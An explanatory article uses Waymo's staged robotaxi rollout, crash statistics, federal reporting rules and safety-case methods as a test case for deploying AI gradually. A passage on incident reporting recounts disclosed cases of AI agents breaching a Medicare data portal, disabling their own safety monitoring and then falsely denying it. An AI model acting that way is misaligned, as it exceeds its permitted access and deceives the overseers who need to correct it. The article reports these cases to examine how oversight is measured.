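# Waymo as a test case for the gradual and safe deployment of AI systems

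## How did Waymo introduce driverless cars, and why is it held up as a model for AI?

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Riders order a car through an app, and it arrives with nobody in the driver's seat. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) feed data to software that does all the driving. Writers on AI safety and regulation often cite Waymo because few companies have let an AI system do something dangerous among the public for so long. Some take Waymo as proof that caution works. Others object that its caution leads to avoidable deaths, or doubt that people can learn much from a taxi service about general-purpose AI, the models behind chatbots and software agents, which people can use for almost any task.

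### From a Phoenix suburb to 15 cities

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, well before the boom in deep learning, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. It became a separate company in December 2016. In autumn 2017 it began sending cars with no one in the driver's seat onto public roads in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and in October 2020 it opened a driverless service in the area to the general public. It dropped its San Francisco waiting list in June 2024 and its Los Angeles one that November, then expanded to Austin and Atlanta in 2025 in partnership with Uber. The project therefore took eleven years to offer driverless rides to the general public in one suburban area, and nearly four more to do so in a second city.

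Growth then sped up, but later became uneven. FutureSearch's *Waymo weekly paid rides Q4 2026* lists official counts of 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025, more than 400,000 in early February 2026 and 500,000 in late March. Waymo was still reporting more than half a million trips a week in mid-November, although its *2025 year in review* (2025) had described it as on a path to one million a week by the end of 2026.

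Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It operates in 15 US cities and plans to expand to London, Tokyo, Singapore and Canada (Reuters, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*). The cars are very unevenly spread. In September, Bloomberg estimated that there were more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area and over 900 in Los Angeles, but only about 100 in Dallas and a few dozen in Denver (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*). Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, estimates that California alone accounted for about 357,000 rides a week that month.

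### How Waymo opens a city

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather conditions it should be able to handle. The most visible part of Waymo's domain is the geofence, a mapped boundary that the driverless car may not leave. Unlike a human driver, a Waymo car that can drive in Phoenix is not allowed to drive in Denver until the company extends the domain to cover it. In a staged rollout, the company widens the domain gradually, taking each step only after it has evidence from the previous one.

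Waymo begins in a new city by mapping it. Its plans for Germany, announced in August 2026, started with mapping a city's streets and running tests with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes the detailed map as a kind of memory that frees the onboard computer to handle whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. The specialists are safety drivers, who take over if the software makes a mistake. Once Waymo judges that the cars no longer need them, it removes them and opens rides to its own staff, then to invited members of the public, and then to everyone.

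Waymo's expansion in Dallas illustrates the later steps. The company started there in February 2026 with people from a sign-up list, had carried nearly 150,000 of them by 4 August, and on that day opened the service to anyone with the app, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). It did not yet offer airport or freeway trips. It was already running driverless tests at the terminals of Love Field airport, and it described driverless testing on the city's freeways as the final step before offering freeway trips to riders.

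Waymo has since moved through the stages much faster in other cities. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that San Diego and Tampa took their first riders from a sign-up list at the start of September, and a Waymo *From the road* post announced open service in both on 14 October. The invited stage lasted six weeks, compared with six months in Dallas. Later in October, the company added nearly 250 square miles to its geofences in five places within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). These dates are consistent with two explanations. Earlier patience may have made the faster pace possible, since much of what the software learned in Phoenix or Dallas should carry over to Tampa. Growth targets may also have begun to shorten the stages.

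Even at the last stage, people stay involved through remote assistance. When the software can't determine how to proceed, such as at a blocked lane, it can send a question to a person elsewhere, who answers while the software stays in control of the car. Hubbard found that Waymo's California cars stopped for such help 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times per 100 rides. The rate was 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same as in the previous quarter, so the need for help grew in line with the miles driven, though two quarters are too few to show a trend.

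Some states largely leave the order of the steps to Waymo. Arizona, where the rollout began, relies mostly on the company's own certification. California sets the steps by law. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. An applicant must declare the car's operational design domain and, for deployment, certify that the car cannot drive itself outside that domain. The California Public Utilities Commission separately decides which companies may carry passengers and charge them. It approved paid, round-the-clock driverless service in San Francisco in August 2023. Three years later it expanded Waymo's permission to 18 counties, and Waymo opened service in San Diego within weeks.

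Regulators can also narrow a permit. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state as an "imminent hazard", according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026). The ban complicates the case for gradual deployment, because Waymo had introduced freeway driving in stages. Its staff had been taking driverless freeway trips around Phoenix since January 2024, and the public got freeway rides in November 2025. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, recalled the software of 3,871 vehicles, and resumed in late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a construction closure on US 101, and a day later another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate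 280. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the US 101 encounters. It then halted freeway rides in the five of its 13 operating areas that offered them, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

Because freeway driving was a separate step, the state could stop it and leave the taxis running on surface streets. But after almost two years of staff trips, Waymo still did not have the construction-zone problem under control when it opened freeway rides to the public, and a recall did not fix it.

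### Two decades against a few hours

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will spread through society over decades, much as electricity did. They use the history of self-driving cars as evidence about how fast AI can improve at dangerous work and whether careless companies gain a competitive advantage.

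Narayanan and Kapoor explain the pace of driverless car development with a feedback loop. Better software lets cars drive in more realistic conditions, the driving yields better data, and the data improve the software. AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, used a similar loop, playing against itself, to become better at chess than any human within hours, while the loop for cars took more than two decades. DeepMind could run millions of games because losing at chess hurts nobody, but no company can put a million half-trained cars on the road. Safety therefore limits how much bigger each round of learning can be than the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limit wherever mistakes have serious consequences and simulation doesn't reproduce real conditions well.

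A company cannot simply skip rounds, because a small fleet meets rare situations too seldom to learn much about them. A fleet that drives a million miles a year will meet a situation that comes up once in ten million miles about once a decade. Waymo's cars, which were driving 6 million driverless miles a week by late November 2026 according to FutureSearch, would meet it about every twelve days. Waymo also runs tens of billions of simulated miles, which fill some of the gap. But the company holds that nothing replaces driving with no human in the car, because simulators and safety drivers smooth over situations without anyone noticing.

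It is harder to say how much of the two decades was due to safety. Waymo began with many specialised models, such as one to spot pedestrians and another to read traffic lights, and moved to a few large ones as the rest of the field did. Some of the wait was for methods that did not exist in 2009, which a company starting today can use from the beginning. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are counting on these newer methods and build end-to-end systems, single neural networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that such systems on their own do not meet Waymo's safety bar. He may be right, but as Axios observes, the standards he recommends also favour the company with the longest head start. If a rival matched Waymo's safety after a small fraction of Waymo's driverless miles, the feedback-loop argument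 would be much weaker.

### Did safety make Waymo the winner?

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare four self-driving car companies to answer the common fear that a race among AI companies will reward whoever cuts the most corners. Waymo reportedly had a strong safety culture and deployed conservatively, and it had the best safety outcomes. General Motors' Cruise was more aggressive and had worse outcomes. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and critics have often accused Tesla of using its customers as test subjects. By 2025 Waymo led the market, the Cruise and Uber projects had ended, and Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, with the outcome still uncertain. Market success correlated with safety, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the link is causal.

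In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was not watching the road. Federal investigators faulted Uber's safety culture. In December 2020, Uber handed its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. By then, Uber was also trying to cut its losses during the pandemic.

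Cruise's failure was more complicated. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to show officials the full video over a faulty connection but had not told them about the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report on the crash with the federal government and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis a month later, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

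A safety failure set off Cruise's collapse, but customers had little to do with it. A state agency took away Cruise's permits, partly over the company's lack of candour. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for this, crediting light-touch regulation by several agencies and the constant threat of losing a licence. Their finding is better limited to saying that safety was good for business in an industry where an official could take a company off the road within weeks.

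Alphabet's money is the obvious rival explanation for Waymo's success. Alphabet supplied $13 billion of the $16 billion that Waymo raised in February 2026, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, so "market success" here means leading the field, not making a profit. A parent this rich can pay for both slow expansion and survival, and the two would occur together even if neither caused the other. But General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise and still gave up. With only four companies to compare, and the outcome of one still undecided, nobody can separate the effect of caution from the effect of long-term funding.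 The claim that caution affects market success is plausible for Cruise, weaker for Uber, and unproven as a general rule.

Narayanan and Kapoor caution that competition has arguably pushed safety aside in social media, where feeds also run on AI, with TikTok driving its rivals to rely more on recommendations. They see two differences between social media and transport. When a taxi hits someone, the harm is fairly easy to trace to the product and the company's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still dispute how feeds affect their users. Transport has also had a century to build up standards, and in the early decades of the car even manufacturers did not consider safety their responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor write that some future uses of AI will resemble transport in these ways and others will resemble social media.

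### What waiting costs

The opposite complaint is that Waymo has been too careful. The best-known numbers supporting it come from *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They modelled hundreds of possible futures and compared allowing driverless cars on the roads once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. In their model, waiting never saved lives in the long run, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths. This is because of the same loop that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, in which cars improve sooner if they are on the road, and replace worse drivers in the meantime.

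The software entrepreneur Steve Newman has argued for faster expansion, and Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read commentator on AI, thinks Waymo is growing too slowly. Their argument is strong if Waymo's cars crash as much less often than human drivers as the company reports. Waymo drives six million miles a week, or about 310 million a year, which is roughly 0.01% of all driving in the United States. At the national average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers covering that distance would be involved in about four deaths a year. Even if Waymo's cars were never involved in a fatal crash, they would prevent only about that many deaths at their current scale. More than 40,000 people died on American roads in 2022, so nearly all of the potential benefit depends on how soon Waymo expands.

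RAND's result depends on the cars staying in service after they are deployed. Cruise had driven millions of driverless miles when it lost its whole service over one badly handled crash, and a company that expands early risks the same. The estimate also assumes that the cars are already safer than human drivers, which a company has to show before it can argue that delay is harmful.

Factors other than caution also limit Waymo's growth. In California, its cars drove 18 percent more miles in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second but gave 3 percent fewer rides, and 47.9 percent of the third-quarter miles had no rider aboard. Hubbard suggests several possible causes, including a fleet that has grown ahead of demand, cars moving into position for new territory, and the after-effects of the first freeway pause. If a lack of demand is the main cause, looser rules alone would not have filled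 those cars.

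## Does the record show that the cars are safe, and who can check it?

The case for letting Waymo expand faster rests on its claim that its cars crash far less often than human drivers do. Its latest figures, from September 2026, cover the 271.3 million driverless miles its cars had driven in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June. Waymo estimates that its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It also estimates that they had 82 percent fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 82 percent fewer that caused any reported injury. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

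The 95 percent reduction amounts to 55 fewer serious crashes, since human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo had 3. For crashes causing any injury, the same calculation gives about 1,024 expected and 183 actual. Three serious crashes is few enough for luck to matter, because a fleet that averaged nearly nine over this distance would still have three or fewer about one time in forty. But even nine would be 85 percent fewer than 58, so luck alone cannot explain the gap.

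Waymo's figures to December 2025, covering 170.7 million miles, already implied three serious crashes, against 38 expected. Over the next 100 million miles, the expected number rose by 20, but the count stayed at three. At Waymo's earlier rate, going that far without a serious crash is not very surprising. Delayed paperwork could also be keeping the count low, because Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" in this category until it has the police report.

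### How Waymo estimates what people would have done

The human benchmark is the crash rate that Waymo estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo calculates it from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. People fail to report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. It also gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense districts. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything makes those comparisons less favorable to its cars.

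It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The second rate is the fair comparison for a Waymo car that drives 100 miles and then collides with someone else's car.

This method misses some harm. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo car that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101, where it stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. An SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). Waymo's comparison leaves out such a crash both because it happened on a freeway and because nothing touched the Waymo car. The contact rule is fair in one sense, since police records also omit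 human drivers who cause a crash without touching anyone. Waymo cars have also illegally passed stopped school buses, which doesn't appear in crash statistics because it caused no reported collision.

Critics also object that the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a Waymo car could beat it and still drive worse than a sober person in a new car. Insurance data address part of this objection. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied 25 million driverless miles and found 92 percent fewer injury claims than for drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than for drivers of recent models. Another objection is that an empty car has no occupants to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. That is a good answer, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in injuries is due to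 empty seats.

### An outside count

Waymo's own researchers produced most of this evidence. Timothy Lee, a journalist who follows the industry, conceded in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* that the analysis would be more credible from somebody else, but noted that "no one else has picked up the baton". The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, has since done its own analysis. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) starts with 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, covering 977 separate incidents involving several companies. Excluding incidents that happened off public roads or under human control, or that weren't really crashes, left 736.

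They then read each company's account of what happened and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known brand. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The margin of error puts the reduction between 60 and 75 percent.

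The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on which incidents are counted. Of the 736 incidents, 372 involved driverless Waymo cars, and counting all 372 would have made Waymo's crash rate nearly twice the human rate. Teoh and colleagues kept 64, of which 39 only possibly qualified. Without those 39, Waymo's rate would have been 88 percent below the human rate. Keeping them was the cautious choice, and excluding trivial bumps was necessary because human drivers seldom report them.

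The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 or 4 percent higher, depending on the rounding, but that rests on two crashes. For injury crashes alone, the San Francisco figure improves to 76 percent, still well short of the 90 percent that Waymo reports there. The human rates that the two analyses use, in injury crashes per million miles, account for much of the difference:

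| Area | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's, without the correction for unreported crashes | The Institute's human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

Without the correction, the two figures nearly match in Phoenix and Los Angeles, even though they cover different periods. In San Francisco, Waymo's figure is still more than three times as high. The Institute averaged over the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo gave extra weight to the streets where its cars drive. Waymo's approach is the better match in principle, so the Institute's 35 percent probably understates the benefit. But one of Waymo's most impressive city results depends heavily on a weighting method that its own researchers helped develop. Waymo publishes the data needed to redo the weighting,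 and a careful attempt by someone else would be useful.

The Institute's study runs only through the end of 2024, and Waymo drove more than four fifths of the miles in its latest figures after that. For newer crashes, Understanding AI read Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Fault was mixed or unclear in four, and most of Waymo's likely mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. In Scottsdale, a Waymo ran over the foot of a teenager who had climbed out while it was moving, then stayed on the foot for more than eight minutes. These are Waymo's accounts of its own crashes, but the pattern fits the Institute's finding that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did.

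### The arithmetic of rare deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that even hundreds of millions of miles may not be enough to judge how often they happen. If they occur independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *N* miles is e^(−*rN*), which drops to 5 percent when *rN* reaches about 3. Driving *N* miles without a fatal crash therefore rules out, at 95 percent confidence, any rate above 3/*N*. That limit rises to 4.7/*N* after one fatal crash, 6.3/*N* after two, and 7.8/*N* after three.

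Driverless Waymo cars have been in three known fatal crashes. On 19 January 2025 an empty Waymo stopped at a red light in San Francisco was caught in a seven-car pile-up. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* says the crash was not Waymo's fault. That September, in Tempe, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, and a second driver struck him and fled, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). On 7 August 2026 an SUV in Dallas threw a pedestrian about 30 feet into the side of a Waymo that had slowed to about 5 mph. The police said nobody was at fault, according to Alvarez's *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (2026). The count may rise, because a speeding car hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix on 16 November and the speeding car's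 driver was in critical condition, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

The first two crashes fall within the 271.3 million miles to June. They also meet Waymo's definition of a serious crash, so they should be two of its three. Dividing 6.3 by 271.3 million gives an upper limit of 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The Institute counted 4,895 drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving, or 2.2 per 100 million. So Waymo cannot quite rule out from the figures to June that its cars get into fatal crashes as often as people do.

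Waymo's total had probably reached about 380 million miles by the end of November. With the Dallas crash included, the limit comes to 2.0, slightly below the human rate. One more death would raise it back to 2.4. The human rate is only a rough comparison, since it covers all vehicle types in four urban areas and ignores which streets Waymo uses. The data are at the point of showing that Waymo is no worse than the average driver in this respect, but still far from showing how much better it is.

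Simply dividing miles driven by fatal crashes can mislead. *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Matthew Raifman, a traffic-safety researcher at Berkeley, divided Waymo's 127 million miles to September 2025 by two fatal crashes. The result was one per 64 million miles, worse than the American average of one death per 80 million. By June 2026 the same calculation gave one per 136 million, better than the average, only because Waymo had driven more miles without another fatal crash. A measure that changes this much without a new crash can't settle much. It also compares vehicles involved in fatal crashes with people killed, although one death can involve several vehicles.

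Waymo's cars do not appear to have caused any of the three crashes. Counting only deaths that its cars caused, Waymo has had none in about 380 million miles, which puts the upper limit on its rate at 0.8 per 100 million miles. But the human rate would then also have to count only deaths that the human drivers caused, so it would fall too.

The best-known version of the statistical objection comes from Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University. His *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* estimated that Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver. He assumed that human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which meant that Waymo needed to drive 300 million miles without one. That would have taken 19 years at the time, when Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week of about six miles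 each, but it now drives that distance in 50 weeks.

The 20-year estimate no longer applies, but Koopman's condition was zero deaths. With three deaths, the distance required, based on the human fatality rate he uses, is 775 million miles. Waymo would reach that in about 15 months at its present pace if nobody else dies. Zipper reports that Koopman has since put the distance needed for a clear comparison at around 2 billion miles. Waymo would reach that total in about five years at its current pace, or sooner if it builds the fleet it plans.

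Koopman also objects that Waymo keeps changing the software it is measuring, a problem that more miles do not solve. A software update can add a defect as well as remove one, so he suggests that companies "reset the odometer" after each major release. Waymo pools miles across releases, arguing that splitting them would weaken the statistics, and says it tests every major update before using it. Koopman is surely right about deaths. A release in service for six months would cover about 156 million miles, and even with no deaths, that would only rule out death rates above 1.9 per 100 million miles.

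The objection is much weaker for ordinary injuries. At 6 million miles a week, Waymo should expect about four injury crashes, while human drivers would have about 23 over the same distance. If an update made the cars as bad as the average driver, Waymo would notice within a week or two, but outsiders would have to wait for the next data release. Both could miss a defect that appeared only in some rare situation.

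### What companies must report

Nearly all of these checks depend on the Standing General Order, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in 2021. Companies must report a crash if an automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of it. At first the order covered almost any contact with a driverless car. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 set minimum levels of property damage, close to those at which human drivers must call the police. Researchers will no longer have to do much of the sorting that Teoh and colleagues did by hand. The amended form also left out each crash's zip code, which researchers use to find a comparable crash rate for human drivers, but NHTSA restored it in September.

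The order leaves a large gap by not requiring companies to report how far their cars drive. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage but other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. IIHS wants NHTSA to require mileage by month and place, with human-supervised miles separated from unsupervised ones. Its researchers also had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports, and some companies had redacted their entire account of a crash. Understanding AI found that Tesla redacts nearly everything important. NHTSA built the system to find defects and order recalls. A single report can be enough for that, but comparing companies or tracking one over time requires knowing how many miles their cars drove.

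Government investigators can examine a single crash in more detail than the company's report does. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a collision in Santa Monica in January 2026, in which a Waymo hit a 9-year-old near a school. Understanding AI places the collision 40 feet outside a school zone with a 15 mph limit, while NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) places it inside a school zone. Waymo says its car was travelling at 17 mph before it braked, and whether that was too fast depends partly on which location is correct.

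### Incident reports without mileage

States have begun to require incident reports from the developers of the most capable AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

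California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, sets short deadlines for reporting incidents but covers only serious ones, such as a loss of control that injures someone or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The reports go to the state's emergency services office and are exempt from public-records requests. Under the Standing General Order, by contrast, Waymo for years had to report even scraped bumpers, and anyone can download the data.

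Less dramatic failures therefore become public mostly when a company chooses to disclose them. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In one case, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A breach that injured nobody would probably fall below California's threshold, and even a report to an office in California might not have reached the Australian government.

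Nineteen cases in a few months could be a lot or very few. The cluster in May and June might mean that the agents of that period were worse, that customers and staff were using them more, or that OpenAI was looking harder. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need a measure of use comparable to mileage. The number of users wouldn't work, because a person asking for a recipe exposes nobody to a rogue agent. Hours of agent operation would be a better measure if developers separately reported the hours in which an agent could reach the internet, run code or change other people's systems. Waymo makes a similar adjustment when it weights its miles by neighbourhood.

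Even then there would be no human benchmark. Police forces have recorded car crashes for generations, but nobody keeps a comparable record of how often human contractors exceed their permissions per hour of work. The incidents are also harder to count than collisions, which a Waymo car's sensors register and the other driver usually notices. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI described two cases on 20 October in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

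## Can a safety case cover rare situations, for cars or for AI models?

Crash records show how Waymo's cars have performed, but the company has to decide whether new software is safe enough before that software has driven any driverless miles. It does so partly with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The method comes from industries in which one accident can kill many people. Britain made offshore oil operators write safety cases after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

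### What Waymo has to show

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo builds its safety case. The top claim is "absence of unreasonable risk" across the whole driverless taxi service, including dispatch and remote assistance. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and it is unreasonable if society would not accept it in that setting. The service can therefore meet this standard even though its cars will sometimes hurt people.

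Under the top claim, Waymo sorts hazards by origin. Architectural hazards are built into the vehicle, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards cover the rest, such as an intruder getting into the car. Each kind needs acceptance criteria, which set how much remaining risk Waymo will tolerate and how it will measure that risk. For driving behaviour, the criteria have to cover minor and severe harm, conflicts started by the Waymo and by others, driving with and without a fault in the system, and obeying traffic law as well as avoiding collisions. Some criteria apply to single events and others to averages, because an average can hide poor performance in one situation, as Favarò and colleagues acknowledge.

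Waymo argues that each criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows its cars meet it. To test collision avoidance, for example, engineers present the software with conflicts started by another road user. They compare its responses with those of NIEON, a computer model of a human driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the danger. The software must do at least as well as the model across groups of scenarios and types of road user. This test doesn't cover conflicts that the Waymo itself starts, and it gives weaker evidence about the most severe crashes, so Waymo needs other tests for both. Waymo records such limits beside each argument, along with the alternatives it rejected, because people who write safety cases tend to collect the evidence that suits them.

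Obeying traffic law is a separate criterion from avoiding collisions. A car that passes a stopped school bus without touching anyone has still broken the law, and a good collision record cannot make up for that. Waymo also has to show that it is ready as an organisation, with staff and systems that can spot trouble on the road and respond to it in real time.

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) introduced twelve readiness criteria, which the company applies before it releases safety-relevant software, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle. Together they cover whether the cars meet their requirements, drive well in the intended place and have protections against known risks, and whether monitoring is in place to catch new risks. A steering committee and a Safety Board, both internal, oversee the decision.

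Waymo has published this framework but not the completed safety case. Favarò and colleagues call their paper on the framework "a methods paper, not a results paper". Outsiders can therefore judge whether Waymo is asking sensible questions but cannot check its answers. The case's reviewers are independent of the people who wrote it, but they all work for Waymo.

### How Waymo looks for trouble in advance

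The hardest part of the safety case is covering the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Waymo cannot wait for its cars to meet each one, so it simulates many of them. Replaying a recording is of limited use because the recorded traffic does not react if the simulated Waymo brakes, so other road users in Waymo's simulator respond to what the car does. Engineers can also take a real scene and change the weather, the time of day or the behaviour of the traffic.

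Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a second program, the critic, which searches driving logs for poor decisions. Waymo generates better alternatives, trains the driving software on them and tests the result in the simulator, where the critic checks whether the problem has gone. In the car, a separate layer of software checks each path that the driving model proposes. Another component, trained using Google's Gemini model, helps with scenes that need general knowledge. For example, if a vehicle is burning ahead, the car should turn round or take another route even if the lane beside the fire is physically clear.

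Waymo builds the driving software, the simulator and the critic from the same underlying model. An improvement to that model can help all three, but they could also share its flaws. If the model is inaccurate about how school buses behave, the simulator may produce unrealistic buses and the critic may miss the car's mistakes around them. The separate check on each path offers some protection, with remote assistance as the last resort, but a path past a school bus can be free of collisions and still illegal.

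### The school buses

Stopped school buses tested nearly all of these defences. When a bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, drivers must stop and wait, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars began breaking this rule after a software release dated 20 August 2025, which the company deployed widely in mid-September.

Waymo explained the mistake in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. The cars already had a feature to stop them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Each was harmless alone, but together they sometimes made the software treat a Waymo waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and move it on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

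On 22 September, Waymo's own monitoring detected that one of its cars had slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. The same day in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo stopped at a side street, then drove around the front of a bus near children getting off and continued down its other side. A media report of the Atlanta incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), investigators judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

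Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. On 30 October a safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular release, and the company installed a fix on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its Safety Board decided to issue a formal recall. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from before the fix was complete, and reported no collisions.

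The violations continued. The Austin school district had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News. On 20 November 2025, the district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo refused, saying it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district told CBS News (2025) that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December. By mid-January the district's count had reached 24. Four more in six weeks may have been a slower pace, though those weeks included the winter holiday.

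One of these later cases had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The board has not yet determined the probable cause.

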